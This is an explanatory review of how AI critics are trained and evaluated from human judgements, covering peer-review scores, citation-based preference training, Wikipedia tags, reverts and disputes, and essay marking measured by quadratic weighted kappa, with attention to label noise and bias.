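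This argument is stronger for AI reviewers, because many conferences could use the same reviewer. *APRES* (2026), which describes a system for revising and evaluating papers, found that committees of language models agreed with each other more than human committees do. That could mean the models are better at recognising quality, or only that they have similar training and the same blind spots.

Disagreement still harms authors, who may lose a year to an unlucky choice of reviewers. A critic can avoid some of this trade-off by predicting the range of scores a paper would get. Training it to do this requires keeping every reviewer's score, including the unusual ones.

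### Learning from citations instead

If review scores predict influence poorly, a developer can train a critic on influence directly. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built a critic called Scientific Judge from citation counts. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers on arXiv, a public preprint archive. Each pair has two papers from the same field and a similar date, with the one that has significantly more citations labelled as the preferred one.

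The critic reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and chooses one. During reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. In testing, each pair appears in both orders, and the critic must be right both times to get credit, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | 1,000 test pairs | 904 pairs from 2025 |
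|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters, before training | 69.7% | 71.7% |
| The same model after training | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 5.3% | 23.3% |
| The same model after training | 61.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, no special training | 81.6% | Not reported |

The training pairs contain no papers from 2025, so the larger model did more than memorise which papers became popular. With 1,000 pairs, its small lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking could be chance, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science (87.5% to 83.5%). Still, training on citations brought a fairly small open model up to the level of a much stronger general-purpose one.

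Much of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's gain must have come from learning to give the same answer whichever paper came first, so the gain is less impressive than it looks. Its initial score of 5.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, shows that it usually chose by position, for instance by always picking the first paper.

Tong and colleagues also used a 4-billion-parameter version of the critic as the reward for training a model to propose research ideas. A panel of three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. With an untrained critic as the reward, the figure was 73.0%, so citations account for only part of the improvement. Nobody tested the ideas by carrying them out.

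### Merit or popularity?

A paper can attract citations because it is right and useful, because its topic is fashionable or because its authors are famous. Early citations may also attract later ones, as early votes do on forums. Matching papers by field and date removes some of these influences. Tong and colleagues tested for others using 541 pairs in which both papers had links to the same professor and another 245 in which the papers covered very similar topics. Training still improved the two Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these pairs, so the models had learned more than how to recognise well-known groups and popular subjects.

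They also tested the critic on other measures. The larger Qwen3 model's accuracy in predicting which of two ICLR papers had the higher review score rose from 76.8% to 88.5%. On pairs labelled by Altmetric, which measures online attention, it rose from 78.1% to 86.3%. The Altmetric result is consistent with the critic having learned to predict popularity. The ICLR result is better evidence that the critic can judge merit, since reviewers read the whole paper, but reviewers can also favour fashionable topics and impressive claims.

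The main reason for doubt is that the critic sees only the title and abstract. It can't check a proof or notice a flawed experiment, and a paper with fabricated results can have an excellent abstract. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* examined simpler models that predict scores or citations from the same information, and found that claims of strong results, such as a speedup over the best existing systems, raised the predictions. Other phrases, including "efficient exploration", raised one prediction and lowered the other, so reviewers and citing authors don't reward quite the same things.

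Scientific Judge has therefore learned to predict how researchers will receive a paper, which depends only partly on the paper's merit. A more direct test of whether a critic judges merit would use papers that were highly cited before other researchers found them to be wrong. If the critic rated those papers above sound but less cited ones, it would be judging popularity.

Citation counts, like votes, come without reasons, and they may take years to become informative. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first.

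### Reputation and review scores

Review scores may also be biased towards well-known authors. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but many authors post a preprint before review begins. *Who Pays for Open Review?* compared papers whose preprints could reveal their authors to reviewers against papers that had no preprint until after the decisions. It rated the authors' institutions on a ten-level prestige scale.

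Average ratings rose by 0.050 points per level of institutional prestige for papers without an early preprint, and by 0.071 for papers with one. The rise without a preprint may be because more prestigious institutions produce better papers. The extra 0.021 per level may be an effect of reputation, and adds up to about 0.19 points between the bottom and top levels. When the researchers considered only the first author's institution, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

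The effect was largest around ratings of 3.5 to 4.5, where many papers are close to acceptance, so it may distort accept-or-reject labels more than average scores. The comparison isn't conclusive, because prestigious groups might post preprints mainly of their best work. To hold quality constant, the researchers had five language models rate 600 submissions with different descriptions of the author. Four of the models rated submissions 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the description changed from a little-known researcher to a famous one.

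Hiding the author's name from an AI critic would prevent this direct effect. But, as with gold badges on forums, a critic trained on biased human scores could still learn to reward the writing style or favourite topics of prestigious groups.

### Bias by language of study

Written reviews can also be unfair to a paper because of its subject. In language processing, many papers study only one language, usually English. In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) looked for reviewers who judged papers by the language studied instead of scientific merit. For example, one reviewer wanted a paper that was explicitly about Korean to also test its method on Japanese. That request would be fair if the paper claimed that its method worked across languages.

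Experts with access to the papers and discussions labelled 529 passages from reviews. Barkhordar and colleagues used these labels to choose a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they then used to examine 15,645 reviews.

| Language studied | Reviews | Reviews with bias | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 12,125 | 45 | 0.4% |
| One other language | 676 | 100 | 14.8% |
| Chinese only (included in the row above) | 352 | 37 | 10.5% |
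| Several named languages | 1,913 | 80 | 4.2% |

Among reviews of papers on a single non-English language, 71 contained unfair criticism and 31 unearned praise, such as approval of a paper just for studying a neglected language. In 62% of the unfair criticisms that experts labelled, reviewers demanded evidence from other languages even though the paper's claims didn't require it. In others, they dismissed the paper's importance, questioned the choice of language or treated English as the necessary standard.

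The size of the gap depends on a model's labels, and some of these comments would rarely come up for English papers, since no reviewer asks them to add English. But reviewers could just as easily ask an English-only paper to test other languages, and the model rarely labeled such demands as unfair. Most of the public reviews are of accepted papers, so the true rates would be higher if unfair reviews led to rejections.

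A critic trained on these reviews could learn to ask for more languages whenever a paper studies Korean or Bengali, but to accept English alone. A developer could use a similar model to remove the unfair comments before training, at the risk of losing some legitimate ones, but this would not correct the scores. Barkhordar and colleagues measured bias in comments, not its effect on scores, so a developer wouldn't know how much to raise the score of a paper marked down for its choice of language.

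## What do Wikipedia's tags, reverts and disputes record?

Wikipedia's editors can judge a single sentence, whereas peer reviewers usually judge a whole paper. Editors may tag a sentence as faulty, rewrite it, undo each other's rewrites or argue about it on the article's talk page. Wikipedia keeps all of this in a public history, so developers can mine each kind of record. However, many of these verdicts concern whether a sentence follows Wikipedia's policies, not whether it is true.

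### One sentence, four records

*I Beg to Differ* (De Kock and Vlachos, 2021) reproduces part of an October 2010 dispute over the article on climate change denial. The article's first sentence defined denial as "attempts to downplay the extent of global warming", especially for financial or other sectional interests. An editor, DGaw, objected that this stated the deniers' motives as fact.

| Record | What happened | Possible training example |
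|---|---|---|
| Tag | An editor marked the article's neutrality as disputed | The text and the name of its fault |
| Edit | DGaw changed "attempts to downplay" to "those said to be downplaying" | The new wording is better |
| Revert | About four hours later, an editor called Dmcq restored the old wording | The old wording is better |
| Talk page | DGaw explained the objection, and Dmcq replied that the next sentence already attributed the claim to other people | A criticism and a reply |

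Wikipedia editors can tag a whole article or a particular sentence. When one editor changes a sentence and another reverts the change, they disagree about which version is better, so anyone who uses these edits as training data has to decide which editor to believe. Anthropic's preference model pretraining largely avoided this problem by using only reverts of suspected vandalism.

### Mostly missing citations

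For *WikiSQE*, Ando, Sekine and Komachi (2024) collected tagged sentences from the full history of English Wikipedia up to March 2019. They started with Wikipedia's 344 tags for marking faults within an article, chose 147 that concern the quality of a sentence, and added six that were common in older versions. A program then found every sentence with one of these 153 tags. It discarded sentences that had fewer than ten words, contained formatting code or began with a lower-case letter, since many of these were headings or fragments. It also deleted the tags and citation markers and removed duplicates, which left 3,417,909 sentences.

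For each group of tags, the researchers fine-tuned small language models to tell tagged sentences from untagged ones. The table gives the results for one of these models, DeBERTa. Half of the test sentences had tags, so flagging every sentence would give an F1 of 0.67.

| Group | Example of a tag | Sentences | Share | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | "Citation needed" | 2,687,535 | 78.6% | 0.73 |
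| Missing information | "Who?" | 310,853 | 9.1% | 0.85 |
| Other | "Sic" (an error copied from the source) | 188,969 | 5.5% | 0.83 |
| Wording and meaning | "Clarification needed" | 160,350 | 4.7% | 0.73 |
| Disputed claims | "Dubious" | 70,202 | 2.1% | 0.74 |

Sentences tagged "citation needed" make up 69% of the data and outnumber disputed claims 34 to 1. A critic trained on this mix would mostly learn to recognise statements that editors want sourced. That is useful, but the tag doesn't mean that a statement is wrong. One tagged sentence dates the word "kendo" to 1 August 1919, which may well be correct. The "dubious" tag is closer to a judgement about truth, and one editor used it for the claim that English can count as a Romance language. A developer who wants a critic of factual errors would have to start with the disputed claims, which are the smallest group and include some tagged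 for bias or relevance instead.

The classifiers did best on faults that show in the wording. F1 was 0.93 for "sic" and 0.89 for "who?", which often follows a phrase such as "many analysts". It was 0.70 for "citation needed". For "dubious" it was only 0.76, because spotting a doubtful claim takes knowledge of the subject.

Ando and colleagues also showed online workers pairs of sentences and asked which one deserved a given tag. DeBERTa was more accurate than the workers on ten of eleven tags, even though it had the harder task of judging one sentence at a time. The exception was "citation needed", where the workers scored 75.5% and DeBERTa 69.5%. The workers saw only ten pairs for each tag, so small differences could be due to chance.

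### Untagged sentences are not sound sentences

These classifiers treated untagged sentences as sound, which carries the same risk as treating uncommented code as correct. Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026) show in *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* how unreliable it is to assume that a sentence is fine because editors left it alone. They took about 100 statements from random English articles and labelled half as needing a citation and half as not, based on whether editors had provided one. Checking by hand, they found that 85 needed a citation and only 14 did not, so at least 35 of the roughly 50 statements labelled as not needing one were mislabelled.

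Correcting the labels raised the measured accuracy of Quaremba and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3 model from 63% to 87%, which they take as evidence that the model works on ordinary articles. But a critic that always answered "citation needed" would score 86% on the corrected English labels. In Italian it would score 89%, compared with the model's 70%. The test can't show whether the model recognises statements that don't need a citation, because it contains too few of them.

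Another problem with WikiSQE is that its untagged examples appear to include sentences that had citations before the program deleted the markers. A properly cited statistic then looks just like an uncited one, but is labeled as sound. A classifier can't separate them from the text alone, which may help explain the low score on "citation needed".

We also can't measure the true number of false alarms from tags. Ando and colleagues report that "citation needed" appears on only 0.02% of sentences. Suppose a critic flags 70% of tagged sentences and 30% of untagged ones, roughly as DeBERTa did. In a million sentences, it would flag 140 of the 200 with tags and about 300,000 without. Many of those 300,000 may need a citation, so we can't count them all as false alarms.

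### Learning where citations belong

*Citation Needed* (Redi, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) instead takes its training examples from Wikipedia's Featured Articles, which editors have reviewed closely and judged to be of the highest quality. It labels a sentence as needing a citation if it has one, and as not needing one if it comes from a paragraph with no citations.

Redi and colleagues' neural network reached an average F1 of 0.90 on these articles, compared with 0.77 for individual Wikipedia editors who judged sentences with the citations hidden. The editors asked for too many citations. Redi and colleagues suggest that the network did better because it had learned from the combined decisions of many editors. But knowing how articles are laid out also helps on this test. The opening section of an article usually omits citations that appear further down, and being in that section was the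 strongest single sign that a sentence had none. An editor who asks for a source there may be right that the claim needs support, even though the sentence has no citation in the article.

The researchers had hoped to learn why editors ask for citations by reading the optional reason field in the "citation needed" tag. They examined more than 200,000 entries and found that editors often used the field for other things, such as the date or a broken link. The researchers therefore made their own list of reasons and paid online workers to apply it to 4,000 cited sentences. A network trained on these labels recognised historical and scientific claims fairly well (F1 of about 0.6), but almost never recognised controversial ones (0.04).

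The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, now uses a newer critic of this kind. Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*, trained it on 100,000 sentences from Featured Articles in five languages. They chose a very small model because it has to run on ordinary processors in under half a second. It was right 68% of the time across ten languages, compared with 57% for the best of four older open models without special training.

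Quaremba and colleagues found a similar advantage over newer models. Their fine-tuned Llama 3 model averaged 71% accuracy across 18 languages, compared with 63% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62% for GPT-5.2, even when the latter two had examples to follow. The fine-tuned model reached 90% in English.

The two projects define the task differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Baigutanova and colleagues count every uncited sentence in a Featured Article as not needing a citation. Quaremba and colleagues assume that a citation at the end of a paragraph covers the whole paragraph. In English, 43% of sentences count as not needing a citation under the first rule and less than 2% under the second. Citation customs also differ between languages. In the typical German Featured Article, only 23% of sentences have a citation, partly because German editors often list their sources at the end.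 A critic trained on these articles would learn that statements in German need less support.

Readers and editors may also want citations in different places. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (Ando and Harada, 2026), 402 people saw pairs of sentences from WikiSQE and chose which one should have a citation. They chose sentences with a "citation needed" tag 58.7% of the time. Ten of eleven language models chose them more often, up to 74.8% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All eleven models chose sentences containing numbers less often than people did.

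Ando and Harada think the models picked up Wikipedia's habits in training. The models may instead have been better than the human judges at spotting unsupported claims, since only one person judged each pair. Training on the human choices raised agreement with people by a relative 9–12% for three of the five models and slightly lowered it for the other two.

### Labels inferred from repairs

Featured Articles supply few examples of biased or unclear sentences, because reviewers have removed most of them. In *Automatically Labeling Low Quality Content on Wikipedia*, Asthana, Tobar Thommel and colleagues (2021) found examples in sentences that editors had fixed. When an editor changed "it is believed" to "Tourette's is believed" in an article on Tourette's syndrome, the earlier sentence became an example of one that needed clarifying.

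Simple rules identified each kind of repair. Nine experienced editors checked these rules by labelling 434 edits, with at least three editors judging each. An edit counted as a given kind of repair if at least one editor said so. In the last column, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Repair | What the rule looks for | Share of all 434 edits | Share of edits the rule picked | Agreement |
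|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a citation | A new citation | 24% | 94% | 0.59 |
| Removing bias | "POV" (point of view) or "pointy" in the editor's note, and one changed line | 41% | 70% | 0.02 |
| Clarifying | At most 10 words added and 5 removed | 75% | 73% | 0.17 |

The citation rule works well. The clarification rule did no better than picking edits at random, since 75% of all edits already counted as clarifications. The result for bias is harder to interpret because the editors hardly agreed on which edits removed it. Asthana and colleagues point out that the rule relies on a note by the person who made the edit, which may be better evidence of the edit's purpose than an outsider's opinion.

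They then trained a neural network on 39,122 sentences to which editors had later added citations, plus an equal number of uncited sentences from Featured Articles. On 300,000 sentences from weaker articles, its F1 was 0.60, compared with 0.48 for a network trained only on Featured Articles. But its F1 was higher mainly because it flagged more sentences. The reported precision and recall imply that it classified about 55% of sentences correctly, compared with 59% for the other network. The test labels are also doubtful because they treat many uncited sentences in weak articles as not needing a citation.

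The bias classifier could succeed partly by recognising polished writing, because its biased examples came from articles of every quality and its neutral ones from Featured Articles. When the neutral examples came from the same kind of edit as the biased ones, its precision fell from 0.79 to 0.42. Asthana and colleagues attribute the drop to the test labels, which came from online workers. One of the researchers, an experienced editor, checked five sentences that the workers had called neutral and found problems in four. Faulty labels and the classifier's reliance on polished writing may both have contributed to the drop.

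Language models have also struggled to match editors' judgements of bias. In *Seeing Like an AI*, a 2024 comparison of models with Wikipedia's editors, the best prompt identified biased edits with 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked to remove the bias, the models usually deleted the words that editors had deleted, but also made many other changes. Online workers preferred the models' versions to the editors'. If experienced editors agree as little as they did in Asthana and colleagues' study, 64% may be close to the best possible score.

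### Who wins a revert conflict?

Asthana and colleagues excluded edits that someone soon reverted, so DGaw's rewording would not have counted as a repair. Excluding them makes sense for vandalism, where the person who restores the text is almost always right. *Wikimedia data for AI* (2024) describes models fine-tuned in 47 languages to catch vandalism by predicting whether editors will revert a change.

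When editors disagree honestly, the surviving version is weaker evidence of quality. It may have survived because the other editor gave up, had fewer allies or knew the rules less well. The policies can also favour a version for reasons other than truth. Under the verifiability policy, editors may remove a true statement that has no source and keep a false one that has a respectable source. Still, the policies often favour the true version. In the climate dispute, another editor argued that neutrality doesn't require Wikipedia to make fringe claims look more credible than they are.

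Wikidata is a database that volunteers edit in much the same way as Wikipedia. *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) cites research by the Wikimedia Foundation in which Wikidata reverts were linked more closely to users' characteristics than to the content of the entries. This doesn't prove the reverts were unfair, since newcomers may make more mistakes. But a critic trained on reverts could learn to prefer the style of established editors, much as one trained on forum votes could learn the habits of people with gold badges.

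The absence of a revert is also weak evidence of approval. Staff on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's project tracker, describe an analysis of new text that less experienced editors had added to English Wikipedia. "Peacock" words, which promote a subject instead of describing it, appeared in 56% of the additions. Other editors reverted 22% of those additions, compared with about 15% of additions without such words. A critic trained to treat every surviving edit as sound would learn to accept most promotional writing.

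The Wikimedia Foundation is using a language model to prevent some of these reverts. A feature called Tone Check prompts newcomers to reconsider promotional wording before they publish it. Staff note on Wikimedia Phabricator that the model needs separate testing on each language's Wikipedia, partly because each has its own rules about what counts as biased.

### Arguments on the talk page

Talk pages contain the reasons that tags and reverts usually lack. *A Piece of My Mind* (2016) introduced the first collection of talk-page arguments for training models to detect disputes. Its non-dispute examples came from pages that had never had a dispute tag, although some may have contained disputes that nobody tagged.

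De Kock and Vlachos built a larger resource, WikiDisputes, with 7,425 conversations. For each dispute tag, they found the talk-page conversation closest in time that included the editor who added the tag. They kept conversations of 5 to 50 messages with at least two participants, and inserted the notes that editors had attached to their changes at the time. These notes are often necessary to follow the argument. In the climate dispute, DGaw asked what "infuding" meant, a word that appeared only in Dmcq's note on the revert. Of 100 conversations checked, 88 were real disagreements.

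The label records whether the editors later asked a volunteer to mediate, which happened in 201 cases. De Kock and Vlachos treat this as a sign that the discussion had failed. But editors who never asked may have given up or not known that mediation existed. When the researchers judged 35 conversations themselves, they agreed with the label in 25. Their best model scored 0.29 at predicting mediation, on a measure where guessing would give about 0.10. Even a perfect model of this kind would assess how people argue rather than who is right.

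The arguments are more useful than the label for training a critic of the text itself. A developer could pair DGaw's objection with the sentence it addressed, then check whether later versions of the article resolved the objection. A lasting change that both editors accepted would be better evidence than the first edit or the revert.

Deletion debates come closer to a complete verdict, because each participant argues for keeping or deleting an article and an administrator then decides. *Wikimedia data for AI* describes a model trained to predict an editor's position and the policy they will cite. *An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment* (2024) includes a prompt for predicting the final decision with a language model. These records link a verdict to a stated reason, but the verdict is about whether Wikipedia should have the article at all, so even an accurate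 article can be deleted.

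## What do graded essays teach a critic?

Essay raters mark every essay they receive against a written rubric that describes what each mark requires, whereas Wikipedia editors choose which sentences to judge and on what grounds. Raters are usually trained, and often two of them mark the same essay independently, so their agreement shows how reliable the marks are. But most raters record only a number, so a critic has few written reasons to learn from.

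### The main datasets

Much of the research uses two collections of essays by American school students, ASAP and PERSUADE. ASAP, the Automated Student Assessment Prize dataset, comes from a 2012 competition. It contains 12,978 essays answering eight questions (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Score Prediction*). PERSUADE is twice as large and covers 15 topics (Ormerod, 2025, *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*). In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) test language models on two smaller sets of essays by people learning English.

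| Dataset | Essays | Writers | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 12,978 | School grades 7, 8 and 10 | One overall mark; the scale runs from 0–3 to 0–60, depending on the question |
| PERSUADE | 25,996 | School grades 6–12 | One overall mark, 1–6 |
| ELLIPSE | 6,482 | English learners | Six traits, each 1–5 |
| DREsS | 8,487 | English learners | Three traits, each 1–5 |

PERSUADE's builders added overall marks to an existing collection of essays, so the marks are not naturally occurring in the strict sense. *Content vs. Form* (2026) explains that trained raters scored the essays double-blind and a third rater settled disagreements.

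About 80% of PERSUADE essays have a mark of 2, 3 or 4, so a model that gave every essay a 3 would come within one mark of the human mark 80% of the time. It would match the human mark exactly 32% of the time. Researchers therefore need a measure that gives no credit for giving every essay the same mark.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

The usual choice is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which compares the disagreement between two sets of marks with the disagreement expected by chance:

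$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

*O* is the number of essays to which the first rater gives mark *i* and the second gives mark *j*. *E* is the number expected if each rater's marks were shuffled at random among the essays. The formula squares the difference between the two marks, so a two-mark disagreement counts four times as much as a one-mark disagreement.

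Suppose two raters mark ten essays from 1 to 3:

| | Second rater: 1 | Second rater: 2 | Second rater: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First rater: 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| First rater: 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

They agree on six essays and differ by one mark on four, so the top of the fraction is 4. For the bottom, the first rater gave three 1s and the second gave two 3s, so chance would pair a 1 with a 3 on 3 × 2 / 10 = 0.6 essays, each counting 4. Adding up every combination gives 9.8:

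$$1 - \frac{4}{9.8} \approx 0.59$$

Perfect agreement scores 1, and the model that always answers 3 scores 0.

By this measure, training on marks makes a large difference. On ASAP, Jin and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter critic reached an average QWK of 0.80, while two much stronger models with no training on the marks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, reached 0.43 and 0.45. Both marked essays too low. Asking Qwen3.7-Max to explain why an essay didn't deserve the next mark down raised its QWK to 0.51. Much of what the critic learned must therefore have been how strictly ASAP's raters apply each scale.

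### Agreeing with raters better than they agree with each other

Ormerod fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model, on 15,594 PERSUADE essays and tested it on the other 10,402. Its agreement with the human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), averaged 0.860, or 0.868 when the input included labels for the parts of each argument, such as claims and evidence. The QWK between two human raters is 0.745, and Ormerod reports that every version of the model performed well above this human baseline.

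This comparison is unfair to the humans. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) models a rater's mark as a "true score" plus a random error, much as Cortes and Lawrence modelled a review score. When researchers compare a rater's marks with those of a second rater or a model, errors on either side reduce the agreement. A model trained on thousands of marks can have a smaller random error than a person, which gives it an advantage over the second rater.

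As with review scores, a perfect predictor would correlate with a single rater at the square root of the marks' reliability. If that reliability is 0.745, the ceiling is about 0.86. (QWK is close to the correlation when both sets of marks have the same average and spread.)

The reference mark is often an average of two raters' marks, which contains less error than a single mark, so a model can score even higher against it. If PERSUADE's final marks are as reliable as such an average, a perfect predictor would score about 0.92 and a new human rater about 0.80. That makes 0.80 a fairer baseline than 0.745, and using it removes about half of the model's apparent lead.

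Uto checked this reasoning with simulated marks from 0 to 10.

| Standard deviation of a rater's error | QWK between two raters | Estimated QWK of a new rater with the average | QWK of a perfect predictor with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mark | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2 marks | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 3 marks | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The less reliable the raters are, the easier it is for a model to look better than them.

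Even a model that beats the fairer baseline may not be a better judge of writing. In Uto's analysis, the true score is only the average mark that a large group of raters would give. That average includes any prejudice the raters share, such as a preference for long essays, so a model has to copy the prejudice to reach the ceiling. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which automated systems matched human marks while rewarding length and sophisticated vocabulary.

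### Two raters or at least nine

A French certification exam provides a better test, because its organisers had many raters mark some of the essays. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) trained eight kinds of model on 27,683 exam essays, most of them marked by two raters. It then tested the models on another 961 essays, each marked by 9 to 55 raters. The raters gave each essay one of the six levels of the European scale for language learners, from A1 (beginner) to C2.

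| | Two raters per essay | 9 to 55 raters per essay |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, QWK | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Best model, exact matches | 60% | 67% |
| Individual raters, QWK | 0.91 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Individual raters, exact matches | 75% | 59–65% |

The raters beat the model on the first set partly because their marks helped determine the reference level. They agreed with that level at 0.91 but with each other at only 0.83. In the second set, no rater contributed more than about a tenth of the reference, and the model did slightly better than the individual raters. It did so even though it had learned from marks less reliable than those in the test. We would expect this result if many of the raters' errors were random and averaged out in training.

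Wilkens and colleagues caution against calling their models superhuman, and the models' mistakes show why. One essay had many misspellings, such as "mont sanc" for "mon sac" (my bag), and the model placed it far below the level human raters gave it. Another writer, perhaps because of a keyboard problem, had replaced every "e" with "è", which a French speaker could easily read past. The models also can't detect off-topic answers. The exam's organisers now use automated scoring alongside human raters.

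The comparison also shows how unreliable marks can mislead a developer. On the first set, the best model placed only about 40% of C2 essays correctly, so a developer might conclude that it couldn't recognise excellent writing. On the second set, its C2 results improved sharply. Wilkens and colleagues suggest that human raters find C2 hard to mark consistently because the official scale describes it vaguely. The second set also has a more realistic mix of levels, so the extra raters may not explain the whole improvement.

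They conclude that even two raters are too few to measure a model's performance well, and question results from datasets with one mark per essay. With a single mark, a developer can't tell whether a disagreement is the model's error or the rater's, and can't estimate the highest score a perfect model could reach, because that requires a second mark. Having several raters mark even a few hundred test essays would help, and the training essays could still have one mark each.

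### Second-language writers

Ormerod looked for bias in the PERSUADE model by comparing average machine and human marks for different groups of students. For English learners the difference was −0.59 standard deviations, which would mean that the model's marks were on average more than half a mark lower than the human ones. That is surprisingly large for a model that matched the human mark exactly on 67% of essays, and Ormerod calls the results higher than expected. The figures for other groups, such as −0.36 for poorer students and +0.44 for Asian students, look like ordinary differences in average marks between groups. If that is what the calculation measured, it doesn't show whether the model is unfair.

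Wilkens and colleagues found no overall bias by gender or by the language candidates use in daily life. Small biases by language appeared only in essays where the two raters were two levels apart. But this kind of test treats human marks as correct. If raters penalise a foreign turn of phrase too heavily and a model copies them, the test won't detect the bias.

Models without training on essay marks can be harsh in a different way. Kucia and colleagues found that these models often marked grammar and conventions, such as punctuation, lower than human raters did. On ELLIPSE, where five of the six traits concern language, the best model's marks were 0.66 points too low on average. On DREsS, which also contains essays by English learners but puts more weight on content and organisation, its marks were only 0.19 points too low. The models therefore seem to penalise language errors too heavily,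 which would hurt second-language writers most when the rubric focuses on language. The study also found that a very small set of human-marked essays is often enough to detect the grammar bias, so a developer could correct it without much human marking.

### New questions and new institutions

A critic trained on one essay question may learn what a good answer to that question contains instead of what good writing is. Wilkens and colleagues cite a study in which QWK fell by 0.225 when a model marked answers without training specific to the question. Results for general-purpose models vary even more. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97.

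Corsi and colleagues tested whether agreement at one university predicts agreement at another. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, with no training on the marks. The table gives results for a weighted average of the three models' marks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| University | Standard deviation of human marks | Average error | QWK |
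|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 9.0 | 5.2 | 0.607 |
| Nottingham | 7.0 | 5.2 | 0.420 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 11.2 | 8.3 | 0.344 |

The models' average error was the same at Cambridge and Nottingham, but their quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was much lower at Nottingham. QWK measures disagreement relative to what chance would produce, which is less at Nottingham because marks there vary less, so the same error lowers QWK more. A QWK from one institution therefore can't serve as a target for another.

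Manchester Metropolitan's result is harder to explain. Differences in the mix of high and low marks accounted for only about an eighth of its extra error compared with Cambridge. The rest could come from the assignments, the writing or less consistent human marking. Each assignment had only one final mark, so Corsi and colleagues couldn't separate these causes.

All three models gave marks too close to the middle. When human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3. Averaging the models didn't solve this, because all three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with 19% expected if their errors were independent.

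Graded work could partly correct the problem. Adding 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks, an adjustment based on a separate set of 153 assignments, raised QWK from 0.393 to 0.459 and reduced the average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. Stretching the marks to match the human spread raised QWK further, to 0.491, but increased the average error to 7.6 points, so a developer who looked only at QWK would have chosen the marks with the larger average error.

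### Teachers' comments

A mark shows that an essay is weak but not why. PERSUADE also has ratings of how effective each part of an argument is. But the raters' agreement on these was only 0.316, where 0 is chance agreement, so Ormerod left them out.

Teachers' written comments are a more promising source of reasons, but public collections are small. *SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa et al., 2026) contains 564 drafts by university students, with 8,240 comments, marks and other annotations from their instructors. The three comparable sets it lists have 55, 86 and 484 drafts. In SEFORA, 151 of the 371 essays have more than one draft, so a developer could check whether a student's revision addressed a comment. Instructors often ask open questions instead of prescribing a change. A question may be a poor training example in code review, but a teacher may ask one so that the student works out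 the answer.

Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues used these comments to test models, not to train them. They split the feedback into separate points, matched each model's points with the instructor's, and scored every match from 0 to 4. Suppose an instructor makes two points and a model makes three, with one match worth 4 and another worth 2. The total of 6 is divided by 12, the maximum for three points, to get precision, and by 8, the maximum for two, to get recall. F1 is then 0.6. No model's F1 exceeded 0.4 in any set-up. GPT-5.1 scored 0.32 when limited to one point per paragraph and 0.14 when free to make more, because the instructor hadn't raised most of the extra points. The test compares models with a single instructor's choices, so it doesn't show how well a second instructor would have done.

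No published critic appears to have learned to explain essay marks directly from teachers' comments. The 484-draft set was used to develop a system that writes feedback, but on graduate project reports. Jin and colleagues came closer. They found 92 teacher comments in ASAP's official materials, kept the best 50, and had a language model and human experts rewrite them to add missing advice. AI models and people then used these examples to develop a checklist of 166 items for judging feedback, such as whether it cites evidence from the essay. The table compares critics that Jin and colleagues trained with and without a reward based on the checklist.

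| Critic | QWK | Feedback quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Trained on marks only | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Trained on marks and the checklist | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5, no special training | 0.56 | 0.83 |

Training on marks alone made the critic much better at marking and worse at explaining. Jin and colleagues suggest that it learned to predict marks directly from the essay, so nothing in training kept the feedback useful. A version that wrote no feedback marked just as accurately. Even when a critic's mark is right, a developer can't assume that its written reasons are good or that they led to the mark.

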